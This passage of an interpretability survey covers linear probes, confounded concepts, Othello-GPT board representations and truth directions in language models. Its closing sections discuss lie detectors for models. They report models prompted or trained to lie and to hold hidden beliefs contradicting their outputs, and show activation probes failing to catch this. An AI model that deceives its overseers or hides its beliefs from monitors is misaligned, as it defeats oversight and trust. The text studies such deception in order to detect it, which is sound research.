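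In the training data, target and nuisance matched in 90% of examples, which is a correlation of 0.8. The table covers only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best one's:

| Target | Nuisance | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the service | Praise for the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
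| Negative product review | Negation, such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Probes with about the same accuracy differed several-fold in how much of the nuisance concept they contained. More accurate probes didn't reliably contain more or less of it.

In the product reviews, edits to first-person wording moved the probes at least as much as edits to negation. If the probes had picked up an association that the models learned from ordinary text, negation should have moved them more, because in ordinary reviews it goes with negative opinions, while first-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative ones. When Klein trained new probes on balanced data, the systematic shifts almost disappeared in three of the four settings, so most of the mixture in those three came from the probes' training examples. In the restaurant reviews, some sensitivity to food remained, possibly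 because the models' directions for food and service are already similar.

These results call for more caution than Mueller and colleagues show when they conclude that correlated concepts may be no great concern with the best methods unless the correlation is nearly complete. Mixing of this size barely lowers MCC. On balanced, uncorrelated test data, the output T + 0.3N still has a correlation of 0.96 with T, even though changing the nuisance N moves the output by 30% of the gap between classes.

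### Building a test set that separates the target from its substitutes

An assessor should start by listing the concepts that could most easily stand in for the target in the training data. For sentiment, one candidate is the warmth of the tone. The test set then needs examples of all four combinations:

| | Warm tone | Cold tone |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | "I loved every minute, bless them all." | "Flawless. Nothing else this year comes close." |
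| Unfavourable | "Such lovely people. I so wanted it to work." | "Dull. Avoid." |

The *conflict* cases are the favourable cold reviews and the unfavourable warm ones. They are usually rare, so the assessor may have to search for or write them.

No single score on these reviews is enough. Klein combines ordinary AUROC with two others. One is AUROC on the conflict cases alone. The other is *leakage*, which measures how well the probe's output predicts the nuisance among examples with the same target label, from 0 (no better than chance) to 0.5 (perfectly). Suppose opinion and warmth are each 0 or 1 and match in 90% of ordinary reviews. Four possible probes would then score as follows:

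| Probe's output | AUROC, ordinary reviews | AUROC, conflict cases | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opinion + half of warmth | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Warmth | 0.90 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coldness | 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 |

The conflict cases reveal the problem with the warmth probe, but the coldness probe passes all of them. Only leakage reveals the problem with the mixed probe. Leakage would still be 0.5 if that probe added a hundredth of warmth instead of half, so the assessor needs edited pairs to measure how large the contamination is. These pairs test a version of consistency for probes, which requires the probe's output to stay the same when the opinion does.

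Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built conflict cases for probes that are supposed to detect whether a model's answer is true. They identified three likely substitutes for truth and set each against it:

- **Likelihood.** Models usually find true answers more probable. Here, the prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so a false answer becomes the more probable one.
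- **The belief of a character.** The model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the false answer is "[11]", which follows it.

Each of eight probes from earlier work failed at least one of these tests. In the compliance test, every true answer is non-compliant and every false answer is compliant, so a probe for non-compliance would pass, just as the coldness probe passes on conflict cases. An assessor should therefore also include true answers that comply and false answers that don't.

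The same researchers also found that a probe could have been right every time on their own data by detecting the instruction to play a character. The false answers came from models playing characters such as a flat-earther, and the true answers came from models acting as ordinary assistants. When the researchers put both kinds of answer under the same instruction to play a character, many of the earlier probes failed.

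Edited pairs need checking, because it is hard to change one concept in a text without disturbing another. In Klein's study, both judges accepted only 58% of the negation edits. When two language models reread the accepted edits, they rated 12% to 22% as changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or as breaking the text. An assessor should also add placebo edits for comparison, which replace neutral words with synonyms. In the typical case, these moved Klein's probes by at most 0.06 of the class gap.

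The balanced examples can also help the assessor choose a better probe, if a separate set is kept for the final test. For the restaurant reviews, Klein chose the Qwen probe with the best AUROC on conflict cases instead of the one with the best ordinary AUROC. This reduced the shift caused by food from 0.69 to 0.54, while ordinary AUROC was 0.012 below the best. When Klein also considered probes trained after removing the nuisance direction from the activations, the shift fell to 0.34 and ordinary AUROC was only 0.007 below the best.

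These tests cover what the factor responds to. To test restrictiveness, the assessor should steer the factor on reviews from all four groups and measure both opinion and warmth in the model's output. The probes used for measuring also need balanced training data, or a change in warmth may be measured as a change in opinion. Steering by the same amount in random directions shows how much warmth would change anyway. Using all four groups matters here too, because steering the factor may make cold reviews warmer without changing the tone of warm ones.

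## Two cases put through the checks

This section applies all of these checks to two well-known claims. The first is that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello represents the state of the board. The second is that language models represent whether a statement is true, a representation that researchers hope to use to detect lies. The evidence for the first claim is among the best in interpretability, while the second passes some checks and fails others.

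### The first probes on Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can recolour discs on the far side of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "F5, D6, C3", and the network learned to predict the next square. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. Training reduced the share of top predictions that were illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues left out of training every game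 that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the range of error rates across layers:

| Probe | Random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 20.4–23.1% |
| Nonlinear, with one hidden layer | 25.4–26.4% | 1.7–11.3% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong 53% of the time. Compared with the random-network control, the linear result is weak and the nonlinear one is strong, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

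A nonlinear probe could also have worked out the board itself. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a probe that reads the list of moves from the activations and has learned the rules of Othello during its own training. The same kind of probe failed on the random network, which makes this less likely. But a trained network might store the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to read, so the control doesn't rule it out.

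### "Mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. On 1,000 held-out games, linear probes reached 90.9% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the layer. With black and white labels, they had levelled off at about 75%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same range for the new labels, 90.8% to 99.5%.

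The reason is a change of sign. For one square, let m be 1 if the disc is mine, −1 if it is theirs and 0 if the square is empty. Let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then

c = m × t,

where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the network stores m along some direction, a high value means a black disc on black's turns and a white disc on white's turns. Over equal numbers of both, m and c have a correlation of zero, so the direction is useless to a linear probe for colour.

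Such a probe can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. If it did this perfectly and guessed the colour of each piece, it would be right on the 47% of squares that are empty and on half of the rest, or 73.5%. This is close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues found with the old labels and to the best linear result on the random network (73.3%). The linear probes had probably learned little beyond which squares were occupied.

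In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found that a linear probe trained only on one player's turns predicted black and white nearly perfectly. It also worked reasonably well on the other player's turns if its output was reversed. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe had combined "mine" with whose turn it was, which amounts to an XOR.

The choice of labels can therefore determine whether we find a factor. The black and white labels were correct, but they weren't the network's own variables. Evidence from inside the network also supports "mine" and "theirs". Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, so they alternate between odd and even positions in the game. Nanda found a unit that, on odd moves, responds to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2, and on even moves responds to the opposite colours.

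Still, calling these the network's own variables assumes that a network's variables are the ones a linear probe can read. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a unit for squared distance. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of its square. They see the first set of labels as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

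### What the moves alone give away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built an input baseline for Othello. It knows who played on each square and how long ago, but never recolours a disc. A classifier with only this information predicted black, white or empty correctly 80% of the time. Garg then measured how much of the remaining gap each probe closed:

(probe's accuracy − baseline's accuracy) / (1 − baseline's accuracy).

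The linear black-and-white probe was right 74% of the time, worse than the baseline. A nonlinear probe reached 89% and closed 45% of the gap, though Garg trained it on fewer positions than Li and colleagues used. With "mine" and "theirs" as labels, the baseline scored 81% and a linear probe scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap.

Conditional probing led to the same conclusion. Adding the activations to the baseline's information raised a linear probe's accuracy by 18 percentage points for "mine" and "theirs", but did not raise it for black and white. The activations therefore contain the results of recolouring, which is the hard part of tracking the board.

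The random-network control is less satisfactory for the new labels. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on a random network was only 34% to 37% accurate. Always answering "empty" would score about 47%, so something was probably wrong with that probe, and its low score makes the trained network look better than it should. Garg's baseline is the more convincing comparison.

Another check is whether other networks learn the same factor. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method. The models also had similar board features. These results make it unlikely that the labels created the factor.

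### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board, Li and colleagues edited one square at a time. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output matched the edited board, then checked which moves the network predicted. The rules determine which moves are legal on that board, so the researchers could count the legal moves the network missed and the illegal ones it predicted.

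| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Nonlinear, boards that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Linear, changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Linear, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

For the linear edits, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations. The results are strong evidence of use, especially those for unreachable boards, which can't have appeared in the network's training data. The directions came from labels for the board rather than from training on the desired moves, so the edits avoid the main cause of inflated effects in distributed alignment search. The results also answer Goldstein and Levinstein's worry, because if the probe had computed the board itself, there would be no reason to expect the right moves after an edit.

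The edits are also evidence of restrictiveness. If changing one square also disturbed others, the network would often predict wrong moves elsewhere on the board, which would raise the error count. The count can miss side effects on squares that don't affect any legal move, so probing all the other squares would be a more complete test.

The edits work best across several layers. Li and colleagues found that if they edited a disc at one layer, the next layer could restore its original colour. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the layers to scratch paper on which the network gradually builds the board while already using it. Editing only one layer still had some effect. *MetaOthello* (2026) acknowledges that editing every layer maximises the effect but may change more than necessary.

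The same study trained networks on more than one version of Othello. A probe for the standard rules could edit the board under other rules about as well as a probe trained for those rules, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the probe's direction is the only one that would work.

The edits also don't show that the network always needs the board. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Edits still worked in these positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves. Testing whether it needs the board would require deleting board directions repeatedly until new probes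 failed, as Jiang did for other tasks. Whole-state patching between games whose boards differ by one square would give a useful reference effect.

The claim that the network can misrepresent the board also needs more evidence. An assessor would have to find illegal predictions that result from errors in the network's representation of the board, correct those errors and see whether the predictions improve. The version of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues trained on championship games would be suitable, because its top move is illegal 5.17% of the time.

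### Structure among the board probes

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions share parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. It turns the activation into a matrix B and scores each combination as

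score(square, state) = r·(Bf).

For example, suppose two squares have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the state values for every square are 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". If the first disc is mine and the second is theirs, B contains the numbers 1 and −1. The score for "the second disc is theirs" is then (−1) × (−1) = 1, and the score for "the second disc is mine" is −1.

This probe matched the linear probe's 99% accuracy with 56,582 adjustable numbers instead of 98,304. Its edits also brought the errors close to zero. The linear directions could be recovered almost exactly from its vectors, so Lee and colleagues suggest that such directions may be projections of a richer structure.

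As a control, they replaced the activations with sums of random vectors, one for each combination of square and state. These vectors share no structure, yet the new probe also reached 99% accuracy. The probe could therefore have imposed the separation of squares from states, so its high accuracy with few adjustable numbers isn't evidence that the network makes that separation. The successful edits aren't evidence for the new description either, because edits with ordinary linear probes worked equally well.

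The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence. For Othello-GPT, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the random vectors. The probe therefore reveals some of the board's geometry, and some comes from the probe itself and the positions used to train it. Lee and colleagues avoid claiming that the network stores the board in this form.

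### Evidence for a truth direction

Whether language models represent truth is harder to establish. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported a direction that separates true statements from false ones and carries over to new subjects. They took the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, such as statements about which country a city is in. Garg compared their results for two sizes of Llama 2 with a classifier trained on the same statements' wording:

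| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities without "not" | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are the best evidence for a truth direction. The wording of number comparisons doesn't help to judge a translation, but the probes still judged almost all the translations correctly. Testing on new subjects was essential because wording alone predicted truth within the number comparisons with at least 97% accuracy, so a high probe score there would have been weak evidence for a truth direction.

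The last two rows show the limits. Any pair of numbers that makes "larger than" true makes "smaller than" false, so a probe that had learned to detect whether the first number is larger would be wrong about every "smaller than" statement. On the 13B model, the probe was wrong 93% of the time.

Negation creates the same problem, because it turns truth into an XOR. As with the change of sign in Othello, we can write truth as a product, *a* × *n*, where *a* is 1 if a city and country belong together and −1 if they don't, and *n* is −1 if the statement contains "not" and 1 otherwise. If the training data has no negated statements, a probe may learn *a* instead of truth. If it has equal numbers of statements with and without "not", *a* is positive in half of the true statements and negative in the other half, so it cancels out of the average and only a direction for the product can remain.

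Llama 2 also makes useless XORs decodable, so finding one such product isn't remarkable. The product's transfer from cities to translations is more impressive, because it requires a direction that works for both subjects.

The result also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements at every layer. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they ranked false statements above true ones. Probes in the middle layers separated true from false on both kinds of statement. This suggests that the probes in the earlier layers had learned whether the parts of a statement belong together.

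Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that probes trained on statements without "not" failed on negated ones. The newer results partly answer this objection, because a suitable layer or more varied training data can prevent the failure. They also mean that good accuracy at an early layer is no reason to say the layer represents truth.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes how other researchers found a truth direction without labels, by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. This avoids the risk that annotators' labels shaped the direction. But logical consistency alone doesn't single out truth, because many other factors also take opposite values for a statement and its negation, including whether the sentence contains "not" and whether a particular speaker would agree with it.

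### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein ask what a representation of truth must be like to count as a belief. Researchers can measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, but a language model can't receive the winnings and may not care about them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal tag that marks statements as true or false and that the model uses to decide what to output. They think such a tag could exist even though models are trained to predict text, because tracking the truth may help with prediction, just as it helped humans survive and reproduce.

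They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Applied to truth probes, the standards give mixed results:

- **Accuracy.** The representation should generally be right about things the model can be expected to know. The best probes do well on simple facts about cities, numbers and translations.
- **Coherence.** Its verdicts should fit together logically. Probes in the early layers fail this with negation, while those in the middle layers can pass. Combinations of statements with "and" and "or" would be a harder test.
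- **Uniformity.** It should work in the same way across subjects and settings. Some probes carry over to new subjects, but changing who is speaking or what the prompt rewards can defeat them.
- **Use.** It should influence what the model does. Palit and colleagues' deletions provide some evidence that a model uses features related to truth, but not that it uses them as a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein also want a belief representation to be useful to the people studying the model. A tag that worked like a belief inside the model would not meet this aim if nobody could read or interpret it.

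### Truth and its substitutes

A truth probe may instead track what people commonly believe, what sounds likely or what the speaker in the prompt holds true. These usually agree, so an assessor needs cases where they differ:

| Statement and setting | True | Commonly believed | Likely text | Speaker holds it true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", from an ordinary assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
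| "Bats are blind", from a zoologist quoting a myth | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The Earth is flat", from a flat-earther | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Rome is in Italy", after examples that reward wrong answers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The last two substitutes have the most evidence because von Klinski and colleagues tested both. To test for the beliefs of characters, they collected 8,916 answers from three language models and had people review them. Many probes failed this test, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read a model's own view while it plays a character.

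It is harder to test whether a probe tracks common belief or what the model represents as true. Facts about cities, numbers and translations don't help, because people who know the answer agree on it. Popular misconceptions would separate the two, but only if the model represents them as false. If a probe marks "Bats are blind" as true, it may be tracking common belief, or it may be correctly detecting that the model represents the claim as true. An assessor would first need independent evidence of how the model represents the claim, such as its answers to several related questions about bats.

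### From truth to lies

Detecting lies adds another step, because a lie depends on what the speaker believes. In Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest model replies, a reply to a factual question can count as a lie only if the model was told to deceive, answered incorrectly and otherwise gets the answer right. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses these labels to train probes on four models. The definition is sensible, but it relies on the model's behaviour on another occasion as evidence of its belief. A probe could also match many of the labels by detecting the instruction to deceive. Testing the probe on replies that are correct despite such an instruction would help show whether it does this.

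The same study tests probes on other types of lie, with data for three types on Llama, two each on Mistral and Qwen, and one on Gemma. It is therefore easier to check whether a probe generalises on some models than on others.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence against relying on these probes. Cooney tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, across 31 models ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. This is encouraging because it suggests that the signal gets clearer as models improve.

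Cooney then trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and used the models' written reasoning to verify those beliefs. Both activation probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the models' words became much less accurate. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy when lies and honest answers counted equally. This result is partly circular, because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

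One explanation is that the probes had learned to detect signs of a prompt that encourages lying, which were absent from the trained models. The training may also have changed how those models represent their beliefs. Either way, Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. This conclusion is compatible with the high accuracy that Boxo and colleagues reported for deception probes.

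### Why the board is easier to study

The two cases differ in what researchers can know and change:

| | Othello board | Truth of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A program computes them exactly | People assign them, and some are disputed |
| Other concepts to check | The other squares and whose turn it is | No complete list exists |
| Cases where substitutes differ | Every game supplies them | Researchers have to write them |
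| Expected effect of an edit | The rules give every legal move | Depends on what the model is trying to do |

The last difference matters most, because editing a square leaves only one correct set of legal moves, while making a statement "true" inside a language model doesn't determine the correct answer. An honest assistant should affirm the statement, a liar should deny it and a novelist might do either. An edit that changes the answer could have done so by changing the model's tendency to agree. To interpret the result, a researcher has to know how the model's beliefs affect its answers, which is part of what the experiment was meant to find out.

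Exact labels also make errors easier to interpret. When a board probe is wrong, either the probe or the network has made a mistake, but at 99% accuracy this is rare. Truth labels mark only whether a statement is true, so a perfect probe for the model's beliefs would seem inaccurate wherever the model believes something false.

A language model imitates many speakers, so it could store "the speaker holds this true" in place of "this is true", much as Othello-GPT stores whether a disc is "mine" or "theirs" in place of its colour. A probe trained only on examples from honest speakers can't separate the two. To test this, researchers could collect answers from equal numbers of speakers who are right and wrong, label each answer both ways, and compare linear probes trained on the two sets of labels.

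Jayabahu's experiment suggests that the answer may not be as simple as in Othello. The probe trained only on honest exchanges failed on lies in the way one would expect if it had learned a factor relative to the speaker. But adding dishonest exchanges to the training data fixed a linear probe, whereas in Othello-GPT the linear probe for colour stayed close to guessing when both players' turns were combined. At least in Jayabahu's setting, a suitable probe could read truth itself from the activations.
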